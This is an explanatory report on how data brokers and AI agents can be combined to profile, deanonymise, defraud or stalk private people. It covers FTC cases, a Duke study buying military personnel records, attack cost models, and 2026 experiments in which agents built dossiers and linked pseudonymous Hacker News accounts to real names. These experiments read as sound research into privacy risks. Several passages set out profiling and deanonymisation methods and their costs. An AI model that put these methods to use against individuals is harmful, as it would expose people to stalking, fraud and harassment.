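# Data brokers and AI agents: the profiling, manipulation and harassment of individuals

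## Data brokers, AI agents and the question at issue

A data broker is a company that collects and sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. For example, a company that buys a shop's customer purchase records, adds each customer's address and estimated income, and sells the result is a data broker. The shop is not, because it recorded its own customers' purchases. California's Delete Act defines the term in almost the same way, as Bowman and Dwyer (2026) note in *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data*.

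An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as web search over many steps to finish a task. Given a goal, the model writes a query, a program runs it and returns the results, and the model uses them to write the next query, until it reaches an answer or stops without one. A patient person can search in much the same way, but needs hours and some skill, while an agent can do it in minutes for a few dollars. Data brokers have already gathered much of the personal information such a search would look for. In principle, anyone who wants to find, deceive or frighten a private person can combine an agent with brokers' data, but it is uncertain how much this adds to existing dangers.

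### Kinds of broker and where their records come from

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine brokers to describe their business. The resulting study, *Data Brokers* (2014), is old, but its way of sorting brokers' products is still useful.

People-search sites sell or show the public a named person's addresses, phone numbers and relatives. Their customers look up old friends, neighbours and possible dates. The FTC warned that the same lookups could help a stalker, or expose police officers, prosecutors and victims of domestic violence to retaliation. These sites are probably the most dangerous kind of broker for a person in hiding, because anyone can be a customer. According to *Brokering Safety* (Sharma, Kadri and Adler, 2025), a law article on brokers and abuse, an abuser needs one search, a few clicks and a few dollars to find a victim.

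Marketing brokers sell businesses consumer records and predictions, usually in bulk. In 2014, their consumer categories included "Dog Owner" and "Diabetes Interest". Risk and identity brokers help businesses check that customers are who they claim to be. A lender might learn that a Social Security number has recently appeared with many different addresses. Location brokers sell data on the movements of phones. Bowman and Dwyer treat them as a separate kind of broker, though the FTC did not. One company can do several of these jobs, as Acxiom did when it supplied data for both marketing and fraud detection. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people rights over data that companies use to decide on credit, jobs, insurance or housing, but it generally does not cover marketing data.

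None of the nine companies collected its data directly from consumers. They drew on the public web, on government records such as property files, court records and voter registrations, and on commercial sources such as shop purchases, magazine subscriptions and warranty cards. Phones have since become a large source. Many ordinary apps contain a software development kit, which is ready-made code from an outside supplier, and some of these kits send the user's data back to the supplier. Advertising auctions also expose data. When an app has space for an advertisement, an automated auction offers it to many bidders at once, and the offer can include the phone's location and device number, which every bidder receives, even those that lose.

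Brokers also buy from one another. Seven of the nine companies supplied data to others in the group, and the nine got most of their data from other brokers. The FTC concluded that a consumer would find it virtually impossible to trace how a broker got a particular fact. Government agencies can also buy records from brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* covers this controversy, which is separate from misuse by private people.

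### Four stages of misuse

To harm someone with personal data, an attacker has to obtain records, link them to one person, infer facts that are not in the records, and act on the result. Brokers and agents can both help with each of these steps, but in different ways.

An agent with a search tool can find material on the open web, such as posts, photographs, staff pages and old news. Broker records could add information about people who never post anything, because buying a house, registering to vote and carrying a phone can each leave a record with a broker. They could also add purchase histories and phone movements, which rarely appear on the open web.

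Linking means establishing that two records are about the same person. Older software looked for an identifier that both records shared, such as a phone number. Language models can also match people by the substance and style of their writing, as Just Security points out, so the lack of a shared identifier protects people less than it did. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on deanonymisation, which means linking a pseudonymous account to a real person. They took accounts whose owners they already knew, removed names, handles and personal links, and gave an agent a summary of what remained. The agent searched the web, listed candidates and checked them against the summary, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. A data broker would add ordinary details, such as a birth date or a former address, that distinguish two people with the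 same name.

Data brokers were inferring people's attributes before language models were. In the FTC's example, a company sees that someone has a boating licence and records an interest in boats. An attribute inferred this way is a prediction rather than an observed fact. A language model can also predict attributes, such as political views, from a person's writing. A broker's file could give the model more information to work from, but it could also introduce mistakes. Models do not reliably flag their own mistakes either. Just Security cites a test in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. A dossier, meaning a profile of one named person compiled from several sources, may therefore mix facts with a broker's guesses and a model's further guesses based on them.

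The harm comes when someone acts, which may mean social engineering (deceiving a person into giving up money, information or access), doxxing (publishing or passing on someone's private details without consent), a threat or a visit to the person's home. Broker data could supply the phone number or home address, along with the relatives' names that make a false story believable. An agent can write the message and perhaps send it, but it cannot go to someone's home.

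None of this establishes that an attacker needs broker data. Measuring what the data adds to an attack requires comparing attempts made with and without it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent using only the open web finds the home addresses of 40 people out of 100, and that the same agent with broker records finds 70. The records have contributed 30 addresses. If a person with a web browser and the same records also finds 70, the agent has saved some time but found no additional addresses. If an experiment reports only the 70, a regulator cannot tell whether to worry about the broker or the agent.

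The comparison is also hard to control. People-search sites show some of their records for free, so an agent that searches only the "open web" may still be reading broker data unless the experimenters block those pages.

### Practical obscurity and the joining of facts

People have practical obscurity when facts about them are available but hard to find and connect. The U.S. Supreme Court used the phrase in a 1989 case. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the public-record parts of a man's rap sheet, the bureau's summary of a person's arrests, charges and convictions. An appeals court held that the man's privacy interest in such matters was minimal at best. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations around the country might find and a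 single computerised summary of them. The Court also recognised that a compilation can affect privacy more than the same entries do when they are scattered.

Obscurity comes in degrees. A Stanford CIS (2013) essay places most of what people share online between completely hidden and totally obvious, and lists things that make it more obscure, such as pseudonyms, privacy settings and invisibility to search engines. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* includes in obscurity how difficult information is to use, as well as how difficult it is to locate. By either account the broker trade works against obscurity, and the published version of *Brokering Safety* says that the whole industry thrives on eliminating it.

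Harmless facts become revealing when combined, partly because few people match all of them. Lermen and colleagues cite a well-known result by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. In a ZIP code with 10,000 residents, about 5,000 share a given person's gender. Eighty years contain about 29,200 possible birth dates, so if births were spread evenly, the expected number of other residents with the same gender and birth date would be about 5,000 ÷ 29,200, or 0.17. The chance that there is no such person is then roughly 84%.

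One file might list those three facts with a diagnosis but no name, and another might list them with a name but no health information. Neither file alone reveals who is ill, but anyone who holds both can match the rows and find the patient's name. Records of people's movements can identify them in the same way. The same paper cites a finding that four points in place and time were enough to identify 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

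### When an attack pays

Practical obscurity rests on cost, so a fall in cost weakens it, though not equally for everyone. An attack pays when the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the cost, or *pV* > *c*. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a version for attacks on many people: the profit per victim times the number of victims, less the cost of developing the attack. They had malicious software in mind. For profiling it helps to give the work on each person its own term:

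total gain = *N*(*pV* − *c*) − *F*

Here *N* is the number of people attacked, *c* is the cost of researching and approaching each one, and *F* is the cost of setting up the attack. If *c* is larger than *pV*, each additional person attacked adds to the attacker's loss.

For a long time this kept most people out of danger. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of online crime, separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, such as a mass email, from attacks that need effort for each victim. Attackers who spend that effort reach far fewer people, so they have to pick victims of well above average value. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), from Microsoft Research, notes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but that learning the names of a million people's dogs costs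 far more than the names are worth.

An agent lowers *c*, the cost per target. For example, a fraud that uses personal details might succeed with one person in 100 and bring in $500 each time, for an expected return of $5 per target. If a human researcher costs $40 per target, the fraudster loses $35 on each, whereas an agent that costs $2 leaves a profit of $3. Over 100,000 targets, before set-up costs, the agent turns a loss of $3.5 million into a profit of $300,000, even though the fraud is no more convincing. Only the $2 figure is based on evidence; it is within the range that Lermen and colleagues paid per profile. The result also depends heavily on these assumptions. If the fraud works on only one person in 200, the expected return falls to $2.50, and a $4 profile loses money.

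Carlini and colleagues measured such a trade-off on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, but nearly a third of its hits were wrong. A language model found over 600 with fewer than 5% wrong, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. They calculated that the model was worth the extra money if a password was worth more than 40 cents. They expected prices to keep falling, and noted that GPT-4o Mini was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the takings.

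For a stalker fixed on one person, *N* is one, the value of finding that person is not monetary, and the stalker may be willing to spend weeks searching. Replacing two days' work with a $2 search does not change the stalker's decision to search. Skill, persistence and whether the information exists anywhere are more likely to limit the search, and all three affect *p*. According to the Stanford CIS essay, determined searchers with the right tools can always find a way, while effort deters the less committed. Where a people-search site already lists the victim's current address, an agent can add little.

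That argument has gaps. An agent might make up for a stalker's lack of skill, which would raise *p* as well as lower *c*. It might also tempt people who would never have spent an evening on the search, such as a stranger angry about a post. In stalking, an agent is most likely to matter when the victim has been removed from people-search sites but has left scattered traces elsewhere. The cost model cannot show how often that happens.

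### Three questions for the evidence

The size of the danger, and what would reduce it, depend on how well agents profile people, whether broker data makes them better at it, and whether the safeguards work. Researchers can test all three. The safeguards include opt-outs, which ask a broker to stop selling or showing a person's record; refusals, in which a model declines a request that it judges harmful; and state laws that make brokers register or delete data. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, thinks the newest of these laws could matter a good deal. Its *Data Broker Issue Brief* (2026) calls requests to one company at a time difficult and time-consuming, and California's system for sending them all at once "paradigm-changing".

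Experiments on agents can show what is possible and what it costs, but not how often anyone does it to an unwilling stranger. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. The subjects of such experiments may also be easier targets than most people. Lermen and colleagues concede that people whose identity a researcher can verify may never have cared much about anonymity. Test purchases show what brokers will sell and to whom, but not what buyers do with it. Court records and police cases show that harm happened and sometimes how, but they miss victims who never learned how they were found, and they rarely reveal whether the attacker would have managed without the broker or the agent. A test of an opt-out can establish that a listing disappeared, but not that the person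 is safer. A test of refusals covers particular models and requests at one date, and provides little evidence about open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter.

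## What purchases, consumer files and leaks show that brokers sell

Several states now give residents a right to see what data brokers hold on them. The nonprofit Consumer Reports recruited volunteers to use that right, and by September 2026 they had obtained more than 100 files. Consumer Reports shared the files with the news outlets CalMatters and The Markup. The Markup's resulting investigation, *Who's buying your personal data* (2026), concentrates on the Arkansas broker Acxiom, partly because of its size and partly because it sent people detailed answers.

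### The Acxiom files

Across the files, Acxiom made predictions in more than 3,000 categories. Many were scores from 0 to 100, such as the likelihood that a person would spend money at Nike or Buffalo Wild Wings, or was about to buy a Tesla Cybertruck. Acxiom also estimated people's alcohol use and body mass index, and how likely they were to get a mammogram, go short of food or be able to pay a medical bill.

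These attributes are inferred. A companion article, The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026), explains that brokers typically cannot see anyone's bank account or medical records. They estimate income and wealth from where a person lives, what the person has bought and what similar consumers are worth. Acxiom can therefore give someone a high score for food insecurity without knowing whether that person has missed a meal or visited a food bank.

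The files also contained names, addresses and Social Security numbers. Brokers can hold a phone's advertising identifier, a smart television's tracking number, a home's IP address and a car's identification number. With these, a broker's client can recognise the same person across several devices.

One Oregon resident received 58 pages containing a supposed history of their income, jobs, education and spending, coordinates for where they lived, and a list of dozens of companies that had bought data or inferences. The resident said much of the information was wrong.

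The privacy experts the journalists interviewed thought the lists of buyers were the most revealing part. Minnesota and Oregon require companies to name the businesses that bought a person's data, whereas older laws let them describe buyers by type. The Acxiom files named more than 100 buyers, including GEICO, State Farm, Citi, JPMorgan Chase, General Motors and Janssen Pharmaceuticals. Consumer Reports disclosed that its membership arm uses information from Acxiom and other brokers to work out who might join.

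Acxiom makes applicants pass an identity test, which is meant to stop strangers from ordering such a file, and limits them to two reports in twelve months. The 58 pages therefore show what the company holds and sells to businesses, not what a stalker could buy.

The files are not a fair sample of the industry either, because the people who requested them were volunteers and brokers that ignore requests are missing. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) sent access requests to all 543 brokers on California's registry, and more than 40% never replied.

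### Duke University's purchases of military records

Posing as a customer gives a better idea of what an outsider can get. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023), a Duke University team asked 12 US brokers to sell them records on service members and veterans. The team first used a vaguely named American web domain, then approached some of the brokers again from a .asia domain with a Singaporean internet address to see whether a foreign buyer would meet more resistance.

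Three brokers sold them eight datasets. Every record identified a person by name.

| Broker | Domain | People in the dataset | Fields besides name, address and email | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 3 | US | 5,000 on active duty | Branch or agency | $0.20 |
| Broker 3 | US | 5,000 friends and relatives of military personnel | None | $0.20 |
| Broker 3 | US | 15,000 military personnel | Fifteen health conditions | $0.22 |
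| Broker 4 | US | 5,000 on active duty | Mobile number | $0.125 |
| Broker 6 | US | 4,951 on active duty in and around Washington, DC | Party, religion, income, net worth, credit rating and others | $0.21 |
| Broker 3 | .asia | 5,000 on active duty or veterans | Mobile number | $0.32 |
| Broker 4 | .asia | 5,000 on active duty or veterans | Mobile number, age, home value, interest in gambling and others | $0.12 |
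| Broker 6 | .asia | 5,048 on active duty or veterans, some near bases | Religion, ethnicity, credit rating, ages and sexes of children and others | $0.25 |

In all, the team paid about $10,300 for 49,999 records, or roughly 21 cents each. The foreign domain made little difference. Broker 4 even supplied more fields to the .asia address than to the American one, at a slightly lower price.

Vetting varied widely. Five of the 12 brokers, including the three that sold data, asked only for payment details on a form. Broker 4 wanted to verify the buyers' identity by phone, but dropped the check when they agreed to pay by wire transfer. This led the researchers to suspect that some checks exist mainly to ensure the broker gets paid. Broker 3 asked to see the marketing material the buyers would send out, but dropped the request when they said they would not contact anyone.

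Other brokers were stricter. Two objected that the team had no website or was not a verified company, and two wanted a nondisclosure agreement. A location broker said it did not sell data around military bases, schools, hospitals or abortion clinics. Broker 6 said its internal rules barred it from selling health data on the armed services, but Broker 3 had sold such data for 22 cents a person. One broker's restrictions do little to protect people when a less careful competitor has similar records.

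These purchases are at least three years old, so prices and checks may have changed. The buyers were a university team with a budget, and although they hid their affiliation at first, they had no criminal purpose to disguise. A nervous or openly hostile buyer might have had less success. But the brokers that sold the data asked so little that most buyers would probably have passed their checks.

### What location brokers sold

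A location broker's feed is essentially a long table in which each row contains a phone's identifier, a time, a latitude and a longitude. The phone's operating system assigns the identifier so that advertisers can recognise the device. The identifier does not include a name, but the place where a phone stays overnight is probably its owner's home, as the FTC pointed out when it sued the Idaho broker Kochava in 2022.

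The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) describes how easily an outsider could get Kochava's data. Until about June 2022, the company offered a $25,000 subscription on Amazon's online data marketplace and a free sample covering the previous seven days. An applicant could use a personal email address and enter "self" as the company and "business" as the purpose. Kochava approved such requests in as little as 24 hours.

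One day of the sample had more than 327 million rows and covered about 62 million devices, an average of only five positions per device. That was still enough for the FTC to find a phone that had visited a reproductive health clinic and trace it to a single-family house. Another phone appeared to have spent the night at a shelter for at-risk pregnant women and new mothers.

Kochava also sold a "Database Graph" that matched phones' advertising identifiers to names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. The company advertised that it covered more than 300 million people in the United States. A customer who bought both products could match a phone's movements to a named person. These are allegations in a lawsuit that ended in a settlement, though many of them quote Kochava's own marketing.

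The FTC made similar allegations against two other companies. According to the FTC (2025), Gravy Analytics drew virtual boundaries around buildings and sold lists of people who had gone inside healthcare facilities and places of worship. It also sorted people into groups such as "New Parents/Expecting" and "Likely Republican Voter", according to CyberInsider's *US Data Brokers Face FTC's Wrath Over Tracking Consumers Online*. Mobilewalla got some of its data from advertising auctions. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Data Brokers for Selling Sensitive Location Data* explains that the company kept information from auctions it had lost, which the exchanges' rules forbid.

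The law has since become stricter. In January 2025 the FTC issued final orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. Gravy may no longer sell or use sensitive location data, except in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement. In May 2026 the FTC announced a settlement under which Kochava may sell such data only if the person has expressly consented and the data supports a service they requested. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that consent obtained through a manipulative interface does not count. The Kochava order needs a judge's signature to have the force of law.

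In *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026), the law firm Proskauer doubts that the settlement breaks much new ground. It notes that the settlement's term is ten years, where earlier orders ran for twenty, and that its definition of a sensitive location leaves out union offices and places that mainly serve gay and transgender people. Virginia, Connecticut and a few other states have gone further and banned the sale of precise location data, with limited exceptions. Phone companies also face more pressure, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in favour of the Federal Communications Commission's effort to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, a decision covered in Techdirt's *location data* archive.

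None of this has ended the trade in location data. The Kochava order focuses on sensitive places, and for other location data it mainly requires the company to confirm that people consented. Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026) reports that about 110 of the more than 500 brokers on California's 2026 registry said they gather precise geolocation.

### What a member of the public can buy

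A customer of a people-search site can start with a name. A marketing broker's customer starts with a description, such as "active-duty personnel in Virginia", and a location broker's customer starts with a place or a set of phones. For someone who wants to harm one particular person, this starting point matters more than the price per record.

Broker 4 in the Duke study claimed to hold 587,595 active-duty records and said it drew its samples evenly from all of them. An order of 5,000 would therefore have less than a 1% chance (5,000 ÷ 587,595) of including a given person in the collection. Buying the whole collection at 12.5 cents a record would cost about $73,000. Getting a chosen person's record would therefore cost more than the advertised price per person.

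Filters can greatly reduce the cost. Broker 6 sold the team every active-duty record it had for Washington, Maryland and Virginia for $1,057. A buyer who knew that the target served in that area would have had a fair chance of finding them in the list. But a people-search site would probably have supplied the target's address for a few dollars, so the list would be worth buying only if the site had no record of the target or didn't show something the buyer wanted, such as religion or the ages of children.

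Much of the most alarming data is harder for a private person to get. The buyers in the Acxiom files are large businesses, and nothing in the investigation suggests that an individual could buy a neighbour's mammogram score. Such a score also would not help anyone find the neighbour. For stalking and threats, the dangerous fields are mostly the ordinary ones that people-search sites sell.

Location data is the main exception, because it is intrusive, can reveal where a person lives and has been sold to private buyers. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which a week's data on visits to and from a Planned Parenthood clinic sold for $160. It also describes a group of Catholics in Colorado who bought app location data to look for gay priests, and exposed one in 2021. That group had money, a list of places to check and the patience to analyse the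 data. Most harassers have less of all three, and the newer laws have probably made such purchases harder. An agent could do some of the analysis, but it would still need the data.

### How records could reach an agent

The simplest way for an agent to get this data is to read the records that people-search sites show for free on the open web. An agent could also use a paid account or an application programming interface, which lets one program request data from another. A person would have to open the account, and the broker could check that person's identity or cut off a customer that made thousands of searches. Purchased lists involve even fewer technical obstacles. The Duke team received its datasets as ordinary spreadsheets, which software can search in seconds and an agent can use as readily as a web page. For both paid access and purchased lists, the only real barrier is whether the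 broker is willing to sell.

Leaks remove that barrier as well. The broker National Public Data suffered a breach in the summer of 2024 that may have been a record, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Data Stalkers* (2024). Hackers broke into Gravy Analytics in January 2025, the same month the FTC completed its order against the company. The Democratic members of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (Joint Economic Committee – Minority, 2026) estimated that four recent broker breaches cost consumers more than $20 billion.

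That estimate does not measure how often anyone has used leaked records to find a particular person. Leaked records would appeal to someone who would fail a broker's checks, because nobody vets the user and a later opt-out cannot remove a record from copies already circulating. But a leaked file is not updated after the theft, so it becomes less useful for finding someone who has since moved, though a birth date or Social Security number in it remains correct.

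Some brokers also sell data to companies that build AI models. California has required brokers to disclose these sales since 2026, and 32 did so in that year's registry, according to Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026). That is about 6% of the more than 500 registered brokers. Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) reports that the same disclosures revealed sales to foreign adversaries and the federal government.

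The figure of 32 does not show how the buyers meant to use the data, because the registry does not include that information. Stanford HAI notes that little is known about how developers might use the data, and no law makes them explain in detail. A developer might train a model on the records. The model could memorise some of them, but it would probably be an unreliable way to look up one private person's address. A live connection that let an agent search a broker's current records would be much more useful to an attacker. The registry also would not reveal a customer who opened an ordinary people-search account and handed it to an agent, because that customer is not an AI developer.

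### How accurate the records are

According to the companion article to the Acxiom investigation, much of the data is wrong. One person's report contained six different guesses at their age. Older checks had mixed results. Bailey (2013), *Online data brokers know you surprisingly well*, found that Acxiom was right about the reporter's marriage, his white-collar job and the age of his house. A Consumer Watchdog writer checked an Acxiom file a couple of years later and found 21 of 32 interests correct, but the education, occupation, income and marital status all wrong. Two colleagues had more accurate files.

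These anecdotes don't provide an error rate, but they suggest that accuracy depends as much on the person as on the broker. People who have lived for years in a house they own leave consistent records, while brokers have more chances to mix up people who rent, move often or have a common name.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of field. A fact that a broker copied from a deed or a voter file was probably true when an official recorded it, but it may now be out of date. A phone's coordinates are a measurement, but the owner's name and the reason for a visit may be guesses. Income, religion, health and political leanings are often guesses, so an attacker who relies on them will sometimes be wrong about the victim.

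Buyers cannot always tell inferences from verified facts. Broker 6 labelled eight people in one of its Duke datasets "Inferred Single" and seven "Inferred Married", and thousands of others simply "Single" or "Married". When the researchers asked about the labels, the broker said they depended on how many sources it had for each person. It was therefore more confident in the entries without "Inferred", but had not necessarily verified them.

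Sherman and colleagues found other reasons to doubt the data. In the same dataset, 72% of the active-duty personnel were listed as Republicans and 51% as women, compared with 34% and about 17% in government and survey figures for the armed forces as a whole. The researchers suspected that the broker had drawn on an unusual segment of the forces. Some of the people listed may also not have been in the forces, or the broker may have guessed their sex or party badly. In the dataset that Broker 6 sold to the .asia address, the religion field was empty for 52% of people, and some records gave two children in one column and three in another. In Broker 3's health data, one person was listed as having all 15 conditions, from asthma to Alzheimer's, which looks like a data error.

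Even precise location data can point to the wrong person. Kochava claimed that it could often place a phone to within 10 metres. A circle with that radius covers about 314 square metres, which is small enough to identify a detached house. In an apartment block, the same circle could include several flats on each floor, and latitude and longitude do not show which floor the phone was on.

A wrong record may harm the person named in it more than the marketer or fraudster who uses it. The marketer wastes an advertisement, and a fraudster contacting thousands of people fails with one of them. General Motors sold customers' driving data to two brokers, which turned it into risk scores for car insurers. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that many of those customers paid higher premiums or could not get cover. Where employers and landlords rely on background checks, people can lose jobs and homes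 because of mistakes, and the harm falls disproportionately on minorities, immigrants and people with low incomes.

A wrong address can endanger people who have no connection with the dispute. Suppose a woman moves out of a rented house and a family moves in, but a broker still lists the house as hers. A man who wants to frighten her buys the record, or an agent finds it and puts it in a dossier with her correct employer and a recent photograph, which make the address look trustworthy. If he sends threats, makes a false emergency call or turns up at the door, he will reach the family, who won't know who he is or whom he wants. They also have no easy way to prevent this, because the record is in her name and they would not find it by searching for their own.

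## Experiments in which AI agents profile individuals

In 2026 several research teams gave AI agents a little information about real people and measured how much more the agents could find. Some agents started with a name, others with a pseudonymous account's posts or a phone's movements. Most of the people had agreed to take part or had already made their identities public. Only some of the agents had access to commercial data.

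### Profiles that start from a name

Paleka and colleagues, a team from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the AI evaluation group METR, ran the most ambitious trial. Their agent wrote a dossier on a person using only sources that anyone can query online. According to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, the agent received a name and enough extra information to tell the person apart from namesakes. It then searched social media, public registers, photographs, other websites and commercial databases, forming guesses about the person and checking them with almost no help from an operator. It had no access to closed government or company systems.

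About 140 volunteers agreed in advance to be profiled, and 89 of them read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100 to produce. The volunteers rated the accuracy of their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to assemble the same material, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all.

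About 80% of the volunteers found at least one fact that they considered extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. The agent occasionally uncovered affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. Some findings came from technical traces, such as the time zone attached to a programmer's contributions to a software project. Others came from material that relatives and acquaintances had posted online, which the volunteers could not have taken down themselves.

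Only about 24 respondents (27%) thought that exposure of their dossier could seriously harm them. The share may be different among other people, since someone with a dangerous former partner, for example, has good reason to stay out of such a study. The roughly 50 volunteers who did not complete the questionnaire may also have found their dossiers duller, or more upsetting, than the respondents did.

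Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built a much cheaper agent. They randomly picked 30 first authors from a computer science conference, obtained their consent, and gave the agent only each person's full name and main affiliation. In each round, the agent wrote search queries, opened promising results, recorded facts about the person, and used the gaps in its record to decide what to search for next. It could change or delete a fact if a later page contradicted it.

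Chen and colleagues sort the findings of such an agent into three tiers:

- *Directly identifiable information* appears in plain words on a page, such as an email address on a staff profile.
- *Contextually inferred information* follows from a single source that never states it. In one of their examples, a blogger mentions a local traffic manoeuvre and a television series from their school days, which is enough to suggest a city and an approximate age.
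- *Aggregated mosaic information* appears in no single source. If a professional profile shows where someone works and a sports app shows when they visit a gym, an agent can combine the two and predict the person's route and schedule.

A person can ask a website to remove an email address but not a predicted route, because no website holds the prediction. The posts used to make it may also look too harmless to delete. In a survey of 60 people by Chen and colleagues, respondents considered the aggregated information the most invasive, but they disagreed widely about whether looking into someone's public information invades that person's privacy at all.

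The agent ran on four language models. GPT-4o and Qwen3 refused the work more often than the other two. The table compares three of these models with an ordinary chatbot and human experts. Each figure is an average per person.

| Searcher | Facts recorded | Facts that were correct | Web pages cited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 12.8 | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 11.9 | 5 minutes |
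| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 13.9 | 14 minutes |
| GPT-4o chatbot with web search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 6.0 | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 14.6 | 18 minutes |

The Gemini agent cost less than $3 per person. Chen and colleagues claim a time of under 10 minutes, which is true of the GPT-4o agent but not the Gemini agent.

The gap between 96 facts and 15 may be a poor measure of who is better at finding things. The human experts cited more pages than the Gemini agent did, but recorded about one fact per page, while the agent recorded 7.5. A person reading an academic's CV might note the current job and skip the list of prizes, whereas the agent writes down everything. The agents' findings were most often about accomplishments and online presence, and academics publish most of that deliberately. The experts also spent only 18 minutes on each person, so the test doesn't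 show what they could find in a day.

Chen and colleagues chose academics because they leave so many reliable records, and describe them as a worst case. They then repeated the test on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, using GPT-4.1. The agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. When the same model profiled the academics, the researchers checked the facts themselves and confirmed only 79%. The difference may be because people can confirm things about themselves that an outsider cannot verify. The method evidently works on people who aren't academics. Stronger models have come out since, so an agent built today would probably do better.

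### Agents against private investigators

Counting facts favours whoever writes down the most. Paleka and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test by using fixed questions. They hired three professional private investigators, whose average rate was $72 an hour, and gave them and the agent 88 questions about seven volunteers, according to Antipov. The questions covered topics such as family, relationships and place of residence. The investigators could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services.

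The investigators spent about four hours on each case and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent did equally well for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly, including 15 questions that none of the investigators had answered.

Eighty-eight questions about seven people is about 12.6 questions per person. That gives the following costs:

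| | Investigators | Agent, smaller budget | Agent, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $284 | $16 | $70 |
| Correct answers per person | 6.9 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Cost per correct answer | $41 | $2.30 | $7 |
| Cost for 1,000 people | $284,000 | $16,000 | $70,000 |

The agent's answers became more expensive as it went on. The additional $54 per person bought about 2.9 more correct answers, at nearly $19 each. This is still less than half the investigators' average cost per answer.

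For 1,000 people, the investigators would also need about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person, while copies of an agent can work at the same time. Full dossiers on 1,000 people would cost about $100,000 with agents. At $72 an hour, investigators would charge about $2.2 million for them if the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours per dossier is right, but that estimate is a guess, and most of the volunteers are not professional investigators.

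These prices are low for an investigation but high for mass fraud. The fraud imagined earlier, with average takings of $5 per target, would lose $11 per person using the $16 agent and $95 using full dossiers. With the $3 profiles that Chen and colleagues produced, it would make $2. Thorough profiling is more likely to be profitable when the expected return per victim is high, as it might be in blackmail or in fraud against wealthy people. It could also suit an organisation that does not need to make a profit, such as a government. Profiling 1,000 critics for $100,000 would be a trivial expense for most states, and Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, AI gives governments unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy.

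A price of $284 may not deter a stalker, but a reputable investigator could ask awkward questions or refuse the job. An agent can do comparable online work without anyone else's agreement. A model can also refuse, but an investigator who takes the job also risks losing a licence or reputation.

The comparison's most obvious weakness is its small size. Each volunteer accounts for about a seventh of the questions, so one person with a very common name or an unusually public life could shift a score by as much as 14 percentage points. Questions about the same person are also connected, because a searcher who identifies the right parents can often answer several questions about the family. Even if all 88 questions were independent, a score of 55% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. The agent with the smaller budget may therefore be somewhat better or worse than the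 investigators. The 23-point lead of the agent with the larger budget is harder to attribute to luck, but seven people are too few to show how large the lead would be in general.

The test also prevented the investigators from interviewing witnesses, visiting places or using sources that exist only offline. Antipov says this put them at a disadvantage compared with their usual work. A neighbour, for example, might have information that isn't online. The test therefore suggests that the agent matched the investigators on the part of their job that can be done online.

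The cost comparison is also limited because the investigators worked for about four hours, while the agent ran with both a smaller and a larger budget. Nobody knows what the investigators would have scored with another day. In addition, the $16 covers only running the agent. An attacker would first have to build or obtain one, and might spend some time checking its answers. These extra costs could easily exceed $16 for a single target, but would be small per person if spread over 1,000 people.

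### From a pseudonym to a name

Sometimes an attacker knows what a person has written but not who the person is. In the experiment on pseudonymous accounts described earlier, Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, from edited descriptions of them. All 338 had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The edited descriptions still included details such as employers, interests and the names of people the user knew.

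The agent offered a name for 251 of the 338 users and was right about 226. Its recall, the share of all targets it identified correctly, was 67% (226 ÷ 338). Its precision, the share of its answers that were correct, was 90% (226 ÷ 251). Raising one usually lowers the other, because an agent that answers when it is less certain will identify more people correctly but also misidentify more.

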